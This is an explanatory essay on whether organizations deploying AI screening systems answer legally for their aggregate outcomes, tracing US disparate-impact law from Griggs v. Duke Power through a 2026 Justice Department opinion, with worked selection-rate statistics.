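# Holding Deployers Liable for the Aggregate Behavior of the AI Systems They Use

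## What it means to answer for a system's aggregate behavior

Deployer liability is an organization's legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI system it uses. Lawsuits about it are usually over who should pay for a single event, such as a false statement or a wrongful refusal. But some harm shows only when someone counts a system's decisions and finds a pattern. The legal question is then whether the organization is responsible for the pattern, and on what grounds. US civil rights law has dealt with a version of this problem for more than fifty years, mostly in hiring, and provides the clearest example.

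Suppose an employer runs applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men through an automated screen, which passes 120 of the women and 200 of the men. A recruiter who read any one rejected file would find nothing odd, perhaps just a thin employment history or a missing certificate. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group's members who pass, is 12% for women and 20% for men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.60.

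In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), which set a benchmark for such ratios. A selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The screen's ratio of 0.60 is well below that threshold. The EEOC rescinded the nearly 50-year-old hiring and promotion guidelines on December 8, 2026, according to an Associated Press story, WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The ratio is still a useful first check, and the statute behind it remains in force.

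A ratio does not reflect how many people applied, so a second calculation estimates how likely a gap this large would be by chance. If the screen treated women and men alike, the best estimate of their common pass rate would be 320 out of 2,000, or 16%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two groups this large, is then the square root of 0.16 × 0.84 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.0164. The actual gap of 0.08 is about 4.9 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about once in a million tries.

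The two checks can disagree. If 12 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men had passed, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance produces roughly one time in eight. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and pass rates of 18% and 20%, the ratio is an acceptable 0.90, but the gap is 3.6 standard errors. Under the guidelines, a large difference might not count if it was based on small numbers, and a small one might count if it was significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

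The figures show a real disparity at the screen, but not why it arose. The screen may penalize career breaks, the men who applied may have had more relevant experience, or a recruiting drive may have brought in an unusual pool of women. The figures also do not show what the employer intended or whether the screen picks out people who can do the job.

The totals also don't show which women lost out. Had women passed at the men's rate, 200 would have passed, 80 more than did. But the screen rejected 880 women, and on these numbers alone, each has about one chance in eleven of being among those 80. A court that required each woman to prove that she would more likely than not have passed an even-handed screen would reject all 880 claims. It would do so even if the two pools were equally qualified and the screen had therefore denied women as a group about 80 passes.

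How much weight to give such figures is politically contested. On the same day in December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring larger employers to report the race and sex of their workforce each year. Andrea Lucas, the agency's chair, said the reports encourage people to assume that any disparity comes from discrimination, and push companies toward illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said the agency was giving up a key way to tell whether one worker's complaint is part of a wider pattern. Her example, reported by WGAU, was a waste company accused of turning away qualified women as truck drivers, where the reports showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years. Lucas is right that a disparity proves less than people often assume, but that is a reason to investigate its causes, which requires collecting the figures first.

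### Outputs, patterns and the parties involved

An output is a single decision, statement or action of an AI system. A plaintiff claiming liability for an output identifies one, such as a payment sent to the wrong account, says what was wrong with it and seeks compensation for the resulting loss. Liability for aggregate behavior rests on the pattern across many outputs. In the hiring example, the evidence is all 2,000 decisions together, and the complaint is about the difference between two rates.

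Error rates are another kind of pattern. Suppose a system decides 100,000 insurance claims a year and wrongly refuses 3% of them, while the staff it replaced wrongly refused 1%. A customer could in principle sue over any of the 3,000 wrong refusals, but each one, taken alone, looks like the kind of mistake the staff also made. The 2,000 extra refusals that came with the switch are visible only in the total, and without the total it is hard to judge whether switching was a sensible decision. The hiring example is harder still, because the plaintiff there may not be able to point to even one mistake.

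The deployer is the organization that made the switch and chose to use an AI system in its own operations. The developer, which European Union law calls the provider, built the system. Often a vendor sits between them, supplying deployers with a system or just its scores, and it may or may not have built the underlying model. These divisions matter because the deployer may know very little about the system it is running. Bains points out in *When Machines Discriminate* that data sets and model designs are often company secrets, or so complex that nobody can see how they produce a result.

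Computer science and law use the word "agent" for different things. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts on the world without a person approving each step. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan stresses this lack of approval in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) instead define AI agents by ability, as systems that match human experts at computer-based tasks. For liability, approval matters more than ability because it gives a court a human decision to examine for each action. Without it, the earlier decision to run the system may be the only human decision there is.

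A legal agent, by contrast, is a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, as a sales representative does for a manufacturer. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be a legal agent in this ordinary sense, but the company that sells it can.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against discrimination at work, employers can be liable for patterns that amount to disparate impact. This means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court first recognized such claims in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, and Congress added the test to the statute in 1991. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. The federal government has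 since turned against the doctrine, but it remains law, as Bains notes, and states and private plaintiffs can still enforce it.

According to an EEOC outline of the order of proof, the plaintiff must first identify a specific practice and prove, generally with statistics, that it has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. Here the practice would be the automated screen with its cutoff score. The plaintiff would need to show that the gap arises at the screen rather than in the later interviews or the advertising that drew the applicants. The employer can challenge these statistics or present its own.

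If she succeeds, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that this question fits a machine that scores résumés as well as it fitted older tests. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer could answer it with data showing that scores predict performance at work, or by showing that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, or measures a trait the job demands.

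Some scholars fear that AI makes this defense too easy. Harvard Law Review's *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz's argument that a company will have little trouble justifying an AI system, because developers build such systems to predict something the company legitimately wants to know. How serious this concern is depends on what the system predicts. A model trained on a firm's past hiring decisions predicts whom the firm used to hire, which may be a poor guide to who does the job well.

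Even if the employer proves business necessity, the plaintiff can still win with a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparate impact, if the employer refused to adopt it. If a version of the screen ignored career breaks, predicted job performance equally well, and passed 180 women and 200 men, the ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.90, and the employer would have to explain why it kept the old version. Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes the refusal as part of what the plaintiff must show, so an alternative that nobody had offered the employer may not be enough.

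The plaintiff does not have to prove at any stage that the screen scored her own application wrongly. The Uniform Guidelines treated "the use of any selection procedure" with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer could justify it.

Disparate treatment, the other main claim under Title VII, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It usually involves intentional discrimination, and so evidence of motive. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney, a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker intends to discriminate only when it acts at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, an employer who learns of the 12% and the 20% and keeps the screen because it is cheap has not intended to discriminate, but could still lose a disparate-impact case.

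With AI, it is also hard to say whose motive should count. The Harvard Law Review chapter lists the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who selected that data and tested the system, and the users who use it. A plaintiff might find no prejudice in any of these people and still face the same selection rates.

### Negligence, vicarious liability and strict liability

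Disparate-impact law protects only certain groups, and only in fields such as employment and housing where a statute provides for it. If a system's high error rate harms someone but there is no disparity between groups, that person needs another legal basis for a claim, often tort law.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. The plaintiff must point to an output that harmed her, since negligence law compensates injury, not mere exposure to risk. But the fault she has to prove lies in the deployer's own conduct, for example that it never tested the system or ignored complaints about it. Aggregate behavior is evidence of that fault, and it can change whether the deployer's conduct counts as careless. If each mistake costs a customer $10,000 and a $50,000 test would prevent one mistake per 1,000 decisions, the test saves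 an average of $10 per decision. That would not justify testing for a single decision, but over 100,000 decisions the test saves $1 million, and skipping it looks careless. One practical obstacle is that courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is what many automated refusals cause.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, however careful the first party was. The standard case is an employer's liability for what employees do in the course of their work. Here the plaintiff does need a faulty output, or at least one that would have been wrongful had a human produced it, because there must be a wrong for the employer to answer for. This scheme is awkward to apply to software. AI systems act with a high degree of independence but are not legal persons, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Tracing Culpability in AI Systems*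 that this combination breaks doctrines built around human minds and acts. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that courts can attribute a system's conduct to people or firms without making the system a person. That may well deal with a single bad output, but it does little for the rejected women. A human recruiter who turned one of them down over a thin résumé would ordinarily have done nothing unlawful, so the employer would have nothing to answer for.

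Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove fault. A builder who blasts rock with explosives pays for the neighbor's broken windows even if the crew laid every charge with care. Applied to AI, the rule would require the plaintiff to show that an output caused her harm, but not that the output was faulty. Yavar Bathaee, whose work the Harvard Law Review chapter discusses, would apply either strict liability or negligence to AI, depending on the risk, the system's transparency and how closely people supervise it. Strict liability is hard to apply to aggregate behavior because it is hard to decide what the harm is. A job rejection is not as clearly a harm as a broken window, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected, and a rule that charged employers for each rejection would amount to a tax on hiring. If the harm is the gap between groups, employers would pay for every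 gap, including those with a good reason behind them. Disparate-impact law does not require proof of intent or carelessness either, but it lets the deployer justify what it did.

### Three readings of "the responsible act"

The claim that deploying an AI system is the responsible act can mean at least three things, and a case that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

On the sufficiency reading, deploying a system is enough to make an organization liable for the harm that follows, whatever its reasons were. The employer in the example would owe compensation as soon as the plaintiff proved the gap. Strict liability is the nearest legal form, and it raises the difficulty of defining what counts as harm.

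The conduct reading is more modest. The court judges the deployer's conduct, considering whether the organization had good enough grounds for choosing the system, setting the cutoff where it did, and leaving the system running once the results came in. Disparate-impact law and negligence both work this way, although they apply different tests to the choice. One employer may win and another with identical selection rates may lose because the first had checked that its scores predict performance and had looked for a fairer version, while the second had turned the product on without doing either.

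On the no-excuse reading, deploying an AI system only takes away a defense. The organization cannot answer that the machine made the decision, or that nobody on its staff knew how the machine worked. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume this when they write that AI programs "are not the responsible actors". The plaintiff still has to name a law that the organization broke.

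The sufficiency and conduct readings both depend on the no-excuse reading, because otherwise a deployer could always escape liability by blaming the software. But a court can accept the no-excuse reading without accepting either of the others. For example, it can reject a company's attempt to blame its software for one false statement without deciding anything about a screen that passes 12% of women and 20% of men.

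## Griggs v. Duke Power: adopting a selection method as the unlawful act

In the mid-1960s Duke Power, an electric utility, employed 95 people at its Dan River plant in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of whom were Black. Until 1965 the company kept Black workers in the Labor Department, where they cleaned, mixed mortar and collected garbage. The best-paid laborer earned $1.565 an hour, less than the lowest wage in any other department, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1970).

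In 1955 the company began requiring a high school education for every job above laborer. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two tests: the 12-minute Wonderlic, which purports to measure general intelligence, and the 30-minute Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. Existing employees without a diploma could qualify for a transfer by scoring about as well on both as an average high school graduate. The company never studied whether these requirements were related to the work. A vice president testified that the company thought they would generally improve the quality of its workforce, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted in Albemarle Paper v. Moody (1975).

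Only three Black employees at the plant had finished high school, and no Black employee got out of the Labor Department until August 1966. Many white employees had no diploma either, but the company had hired them into the better departments before 1955, and they could stay there and be promoted without passing any test.

Thirteen Black workers sued in October 1966. The Fourth Circuit ordered Duke Power to waive the requirements for six who had joined before 1955, when race alone kept them in the Labor department, but ruled against four who had joined later. Two of the three judges thought the diploma rule had a genuine business purpose, because the company trained its own supervisors. They also saw no intention to harm Black workers hired after 1955, since the rule had held back white coal handlers too. Judge Simon Sobeloff, dissenting in part, found no evidence of a business need beyond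 the company's own word. He warned that the majority's approach would let an employer keep discriminating by choosing "any test that favors whites and is irrelevant to actual job qualifications".

The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Sobeloff on March 8, 1971. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" a procedure that holds back minority applicants and does not measure ability to do the job. He concluded that Congress had aimed the statute at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives for them.

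*Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (Garrow, 2014) traces part of the reasoning to voting law. Louisiana had introduced a voter registration test far harder than its earlier, lax standards. Even if officials marked every paper fairly, the test would mostly keep out Black citizens, whom the state had previously refused to register. Judge John Minor Wisdom held in 1963 that such a test would "freeze" the result of the earlier illegality. Duke Power's diploma rule similarly preserved the effects of past discrimination in jobs at Dan River.

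This argument depends on a history of discrimination, which a new company with a new AI system may not have. Burger told the other justices in private that without such a history there would be no problem with upholding the requirements. But the published rule was broader, and the Court soon applied it where the employer's past was irrelevant. In Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977), it used the rule against Alabama's height and weight minimums for prison guards, which excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men.

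Critics have objected that Congress never intended this. Two of Title VII's Senate supporters had assured colleagues that an employer "may set his qualifications as high as he likes". Sobeloff answered that a qualification must relate to the job. The 1964 debates can support either reading, but Congress endorsed the Griggs approach when it extended Title VII to state and local governments in 1972, and wrote it into the statute in 1991.

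Garrow reports another objection, that Griggs was really a case of concealed intent, because the company introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. That suspicion is fair for the tests, but it does not explain why the Court also rejected the diploma rule, which the company adopted in 1955, when there was no Title VII to evade.

The trial also shows that the courts were judging the company's choice of selection method. None of the thirteen plaintiffs testified live. Their lawyers submitted written depositions, and the live witnesses were two experts and a company vice president. A worker could win without proving that he could have run a coal crusher or passed a fairer test. The company was at fault for choosing a method that shut out Black workers and could not be shown to measure ability to do the work. This is the conduct reading of the responsible act, because Duke Power would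 have won with evidence that its requirements selected better coal handlers.

"Adoption" is slightly imprecise, because Duke Power broke the law by keeping the diploma rule after July 2, 1965, not by adopting it in 1955, when doing so broke no federal employment law. Burger wrote that such practices "cannot be maintained". An employer that had good reasons for buying a screening model three years ago can therefore still be liable for using it today.

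### Business necessity and the validation of tests

Duke Power's lawyer told the Supreme Court that any legitimate business purpose should protect an employment practice. Judge Wisdom had set a stricter standard in a 1969 case about a Louisiana paper mill, allowing a policy that renewed past discrimination only if it had an "overriding legitimate, non-racial business purpose". Burger's opinion called business necessity the touchstone but required only that a practice be "related to job performance". A test can be related to job performance without being necessary, since high scorers may do slightly better work even though the business would run well without the test.

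In 1975, Albemarle Paper v. Moody made the defense more concrete. Albemarle's mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. It then let Black workers transfer if they passed the Wonderlic and another general test, the Beta, and few did. Some white employees in high-ranking jobs could not pass them either. Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job-related.

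Validating a test means gathering evidence that its scores are related to performance in a particular job. An analyst first works out what the job involves and chooses a measure of doing it well, such as output, error rates or careful ratings by supervisors. The analyst then compares test scores with that measure, either by testing applicants and seeing how those hired perform later, or by testing current staff and looking at their present performance. The second method is quicker, but current staff may differ from the people who apply.

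Suppose, for example, that eight workers take a test, and supervisors separately divide them into a better four and a worse four. If three of the four highest scorers are in the better half, the correlation between test scores and ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, is (3 × 3 − 1 × 1) ÷ 16, or 0.5. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in four. By convention, a result is statistically significant only if that figure is no more than one in twenty, so this one is not.

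Albemarle's psychologist spent half a day at the mill and left its officials to carry out the study. The study covered 105 employees, only four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs. Combined scores on the two tests correlated significantly with supervisors' rankings in just two groups. In one group of eight stock-room workers, the correlation for the Beta was −0.50, meaning higher scorers tended to rank lower, although this could easily be chance in a group that small.

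The Supreme Court rejected the study. The scattered results could not justify using the tests across all the skilled jobs, especially since nobody had analyzed what skills those jobs required. The supervisors had ranked people by who "did a better job", a standard each supervisor could interpret differently. Most of the jobs studied were near the top of the promotion ladder, but the tests were used to decide who could enter at the bottom. The study also relied almost entirely on experienced white workers, whereas many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white.

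An AI screen can fail in much the same ways. If a developer trains it on supervisors' ratings, its accuracy score measures how well it predicts those ratings, which may be as vague as Albemarle's. If the training data covers only people the company hired, it contains little about the kinds of people the company used to turn away. A vendor's claim that a model is "validated" is worth little unless the vendor specifies the job, the people the model was tested on and the measure of performance.

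In Albemarle, the trial judge had refused back pay because the company had not acted in bad faith. The Supreme Court held that this was not a sufficient reason, since workers lose the same wages either way, and added that the prospect of paying gives employers a reason to examine their own practices. Federal appeals courts have sometimes calculated the loss to a whole group and divided it among those excluded, which avoids deciding who would have been chosen. In the hiring example, if the 80 lost passes were worth $11,000 each, the 880 rejected women would share $880,000, or $1,000 apiece.

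The defense became much easier for employers in Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries where nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers most of the better-paid ones. The Court held that comparing these two groups proved little. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the workers had to compare the share of nonwhite people in the better jobs with their share of the labor market qualified for those jobs. That was reasonable, because an employer can fill skilled jobs only with people qualified to do them. But the Court also held that an employer need only produce evidence that a practice served its legitimate goals. The workers then had to prove that it did not, although the employer had the records.

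Congress reversed that part in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. One of the Act's stated purposes, as reprinted in Open Casebook, was to codify business necessity and job-relatedness as the Court had understood them before Wards Cove. The statute makes an employer liable if it "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" and "fails to demonstrate" job-relatedness and business necessity. To demonstrate means to meet the burdens of both production and persuasion, so the employer loses if the evidence on the defense is evenly balanced. But Congress also preserved the earlier cases' uncertainty about how necessary a practice must be, because it referred back to those cases for the standard.

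The Act kept the requirement to identify a particular practice but added an exception that could matter for AI. If the plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A neural network that turns hundreds of details in a résumé into one score is an obvious candidate. The exception probably would not cover a later interview, which the employer can separate from the model's score.

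The Act also forbids employers from correcting the results afterward by adjusting test scores, or using different cutoff scores, on the basis of race or sex. An employer whose screen rejects too many women cannot give women a lower cutoff. It has to change what the screen measures or be able to justify the screen.

### Discretion, separate steps and one model for every store

Unlike *Griggs* and *Albemarle*, which concerned written requirements, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) concerned decisions left to supervisors' discretion. Clara Watson, a Black employee at a bank with about 80 employees, applied for four supervisory posts. Each time, white supervisors relied on their own judgment, without formal criteria, and chose a white candidate. All eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that a plaintiff can challenge an employer's choice to leave decisions to discretion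 as an employment practice in itself.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that otherwise an employer could escape Griggs by adding a short interview to a test and saying that the test no longer decided the outcome. The same reasoning should defeat an employer who says that its AI system only makes recommendations and a recruiter makes every decision. If recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, their own judgment will explain little of the gap between groups. If they often depart from the recommendations, the plaintiff can challenge the recruiters' discretion as well.

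The justices disagreed about what the employer would then have to prove. O'Connor and three others feared that employers without a test to validate would adopt hidden quotas to avoid lawsuits, and wanted a lighter burden for them. They added that even employers using standardized tests did not always need a formal validation study. Justice Harry Blackmun and two colleagues replied that employers using vague criteria should not be treated more leniently than those using precise ones. The 1991 Act settled who bears the burden of proof, but did not require any particular kind of study.

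Connecticut v. Teal (1982) had already dealt with an employer whose final promotion figures looked good. A state agency gave a written test to candidates for permanent supervisor posts. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, a rate about 68% as high as that of white candidates, even though the agency had lowered the passing score to reduce the gap. From those who passed, it promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates, or 22.9% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued, and the agency made these promotions more than a year later, about a month before trial.

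By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the final result was no defense. Title VII protects "any individual", and promoting 11 other people did not help someone whom an unjustified test had excluded. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, objected that the plaintiffs could prove their case with figures about a group while the employer could not answer with figures about the same group. Powell had a point about the method of proof, but a statistic can be evidence of a wrong without being the wrong itself. The group figures showed that the test was a suspect barrier, and the plaintiffs were the people it had excluded.

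Under Teal, a company with several automated hiring steps cannot excuse a résumé screen that removes women at the start by pointing to a balanced list of final hires. But the ruling concerned a test that candidates had to pass to continue. It applies less clearly where a model's score is one of several considerations and candidates can make up for a low score elsewhere.

In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), about 1.5 million current and former female employees tried to bring such a challenge as one class. They sued over pay and promotions, which the company largely left to local managers at some 3,400 stores. To proceed as a class, they needed a question whose answer would help resolve all their claims at once. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, found no such question. The managers had made millions of separate decisions, and the reason one woman missed a promotion would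 not explain why another did. The plaintiffs' sociologist thought Wal-Mart's culture left it open to bias, but could not say whether stereotypes had influenced 0.5% or 95% of its decisions.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters on this point, argued that the policy of giving managers so much discretion was itself the common practice, much as in Watson. After Dukes, a woman can still challenge that policy, but she will find it hard to do so on behalf of employees across the country. A large company with scattered bias is therefore better protected than a small bank where a few supervisors made every choice.

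Replacing those managers with one model removes much of that protection. The model scores every candidate by the same rule, so whether it passes women less often than men has one answer for all of them. Scalia acknowledged that a biased testing procedure could give class members a claim in common, and noted that Wal-Mart had no such "companywide evaluation method". In Mobley v. Workday, a federal judge has since found that a single AI hiring tool could be a "unified policy".

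The model makes the company's decisions more consistent, but it also removes the variation among managers that made their decisions hard to challenge in a single suit. A fault in a shared model recurs wherever the company uses it, whereas prejudice at one store might once have been offset by fairness at another. The company's defense may still succeed against some claims and not others, because a score may predict performance in one job and not in another, as Albemarle's patchy results showed. A court might therefore have to divide a class by job, by version of the model, or by store if managers chose their own cutoffs or often overrode the scores.

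### Robust causality

In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that disparate-impact claims are also available under the Fair Housing Act. The state agency awarded tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit complained that the agency approved too many projects in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Excluding housing for the elderly, the agency had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but only 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white.

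Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion accepted this kind of claim but limited it. Figures showing a gap between groups are not enough, and the plaintiff must also identify something in the defendant's policies that produced it. Kennedy called this requirement "robust causality" and wrote that it protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". He warned that without it, agencies and developers might resort to quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against liability for effects goes further and challenges the doctrine itself.

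Lower courts have disagreed about how much the word "robust" adds to the ordinary requirement to prove causation. The requirement was decisive in this case. After the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled against the nonprofit in 2016, partly because the nonprofit had blamed the agency's discretion in general without isolating the specific practice that produced the gap.

An AI screen makes it easier to isolate the practice, if the plaintiff's expert can get access to the screen. In the hiring example, the expert could fill in the career breaks in the 880 rejected women's applications, change nothing else, run them through the screen again, and count how many now pass. If hardly any do, the career breaks are not the cause, and the expert can test another feature. Nobody could have rerun the decisions of Wal-Mart's managers this way. But an employer that rents its screen from a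 vendor may be unable to run the test itself or obey a court order to hand over the model.

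## The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against liability for effects

Justice Kennedy's worry about quotas has since developed into an argument against most liability for effects. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as her agency interprets and applies them. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are not. The opinion, by the office's head, T. Elliot Gaiser, does not discuss AI. But if courts adopted its reading, an employer would rarely be liable for its screen's selection rates unless they suggested an intent to discriminate.

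### How the argument runs

Gaiser starts from the rule that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not invalid just because it burdens one race more than another. Title VII, as the EEOC has applied it, goes further and makes employers justify unequal results. Since nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, nearly every employer could be liable. An employer can protect itself most easily by checking results by race and changing the practice until they are more equal, which Gaiser regards as deciding by race. He reasons that because the equal-protection guarantee forbids the government to discriminate this way, the government also may not pressure private employers to do so.

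Rather than call the statute void, Gaiser reads it as allowing disparate impact to serve only as evidence. When a law can fairly be read in two ways, lawyers choose the reading that avoids a constitutional problem. Under Gaiser's reading, a gap in outcomes between groups can help expose hidden intent, but the employer is liable only if the practice reflects "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

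Gaiser's main illustration is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates qualified at roughly twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that the city had acted because of race, which was lawful only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact, and that it had no such basis. Gaiser takes the case to show that fear of liability distorts decisions even when the decision-maker would not have been liable.

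The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact law is itself constitutional. Justice Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the Court had only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to. He thought the law put "a racial thumb on the scales", and that the government could not require employers to discriminate if it could not do so itself. Scalia also suggested that the law might avoid this problem if disparate impact were treated as a tool to "smoke out" intent, and Gaiser adopts this reading. Gaiser does not mention that Scalia doubted the statute could be read this way because it gives no defense to an employer who acted in good faith.

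The opinion also relies throughout on Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard, the 2023 ruling that ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Gaiser takes from it the principle that government use of race must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a closely fitted method. Remedying specific, identified past discrimination can qualify, but seeking a better racial balance cannot. This principle is a strong argument against the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which allowed employers to set racial goals and timetables. It is a weaker one against disparate-impact law, because the universities considered each applicant's race in deciding whether to admit them, whereas an employer can check a screen's overall results without knowing the race of anyone it is deciding about.

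Louisiana v. Callais, a voting case the Supreme Court decided in April 2026, is closer to what Gaiser wants courts to do. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that plaintiffs could challenge discriminatory results without proving a discriminatory purpose. The Court held that the amended provision imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, accused the majority of turning an effects test into a purpose test. Five weeks later, in another voting case, the Court referred to "our colorblind Constitution".

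In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) oppose extending this reasoning to employment but think it could happen. The voting provision was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction ever to consider racial effects, and Title VII's history is more ambiguous. Gaiser may therefore be a better guide to where the Court is heading than to what Title VII means.

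### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Gaiser keeps the three steps of a disparate-impact claim but makes each one harder for the plaintiff. Under the opinion, a practice meets the business-necessity test if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school diplomas are presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can lead to liability.

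Duke Power lost in 1971 over two of these requirements. Its vice president had testified that they would improve the workforce. That is a rational purpose, so the company would probably win under Gaiser's test. Gaiser replies that Griggs involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination because the company had segregated its jobs by race. That may make the result acceptable to him, but it was not the Court's reason. Chief Justice Burger accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and ruled against it anyway.

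The plaintiff would also have to show that the particular practice caused the gap, and her complaint would have to allege facts that make this plausible. This may be the hardest requirement to meet when the practice is an AI screen, because a rejected applicant usually knows only that she was rejected. The best evidence of what caused the gap comes from rerunning the model with altered applications. But a court will normally order the employer to hand over the model only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so she would need some of that evidence before she could get access to the model.

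Finally, she would have to prove that another practice has a smaller impact and works equally well, taking its cost into account. If either point is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. In the hiring example, a version of the screen that ignored career breaks passed 180 women, while the original passed 120. Under Gaiser's rule, the employer could keep the original if the new version cost $5,000 more to license, or if two competent experts disagreed about whether it predicted performance as well.

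Gaiser also concludes that the 1978 Uniform Guidelines require too much validation. They listed 34 pieces of essential information for a study comparing test scores with job performance, and he reasonably objects that few small employers could supply them. Simpler rules would have met that objection, but he instead proposes presuming that ordinary selection methods are related to the job, which would let many employers skip the study altogether. If courts extended the presumption to AI screens, a vendor's plausible explanation of why its scores should predict performance might be enough without a study.

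### Objections to the opinion

The most obvious obstacle to Gaiser's standard is the 1991 Act, which puts the burden of persuasion on the employer. A presumption in the employer's favor removes much of that burden. The standard is also arguably looser than the one in Wards Cove, which Congress partly overturned as too generous to employers even though it required a practice to serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way.

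His account of employers' incentives is incomplete as well. Under Connecticut v. Teal, an employer whose unjustified test excluded someone cannot defend itself by showing that its final results were balanced, so a quota does not make it immune. An employer can also protect itself by checking that a requirement predicts performance, or by dropping one that does not. Employers still face some pressure to use quotas, because balanced figures attract fewer lawsuits, and both Kennedy and O'Connor, who accepted disparate-impact claims, worried about hidden quotas. That is a reason to give employers a workable defense, which is a smaller change than requiring signs of intent.

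Gaiser cites Richard Primus, among other scholars, for the constitutional danger of disparate-impact statutes. Primus asked in 2003 whether equal protection forbids such statutes and, according to Banks and colleagues, concluded that it does not.

The argument also fits some kinds of discrimination better than others. Courts apply their strictest test to government decisions based on race and a more lenient one to those based on sex, so a constitutional problem with racial claims would not automatically extend to the women in the hiring example. Gaiser cites an appeals court that applied Ricci to sex, but that court was applying Title VII. He expressly leaves age aside because it receives no special constitutional protection, but the leading lawsuit over an AI hiring tool, Mobley v. Workday, includes age claims.

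When an organization uses AI, an inquiry limited to intent may find nothing. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model is not given race but learns that people who shop at certain stores, bank at certain branches or live in certain neighborhoods are more likely to default. These details partly stand in for race, because segregation and unequal wealth have shaped where people live and bank. Nobody at the lender meant to produce a racial gap, and on Gaiser's view that innocent explanation should end the case. The Court's view in Griggs would still require the lender to show that the factors it relies on are justified. The two sides disagree about whether the wrong is a bad motive or an unjustified barrier, so better statistics will not settle the dispute.

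### Choosing a model because it narrows a racial gap

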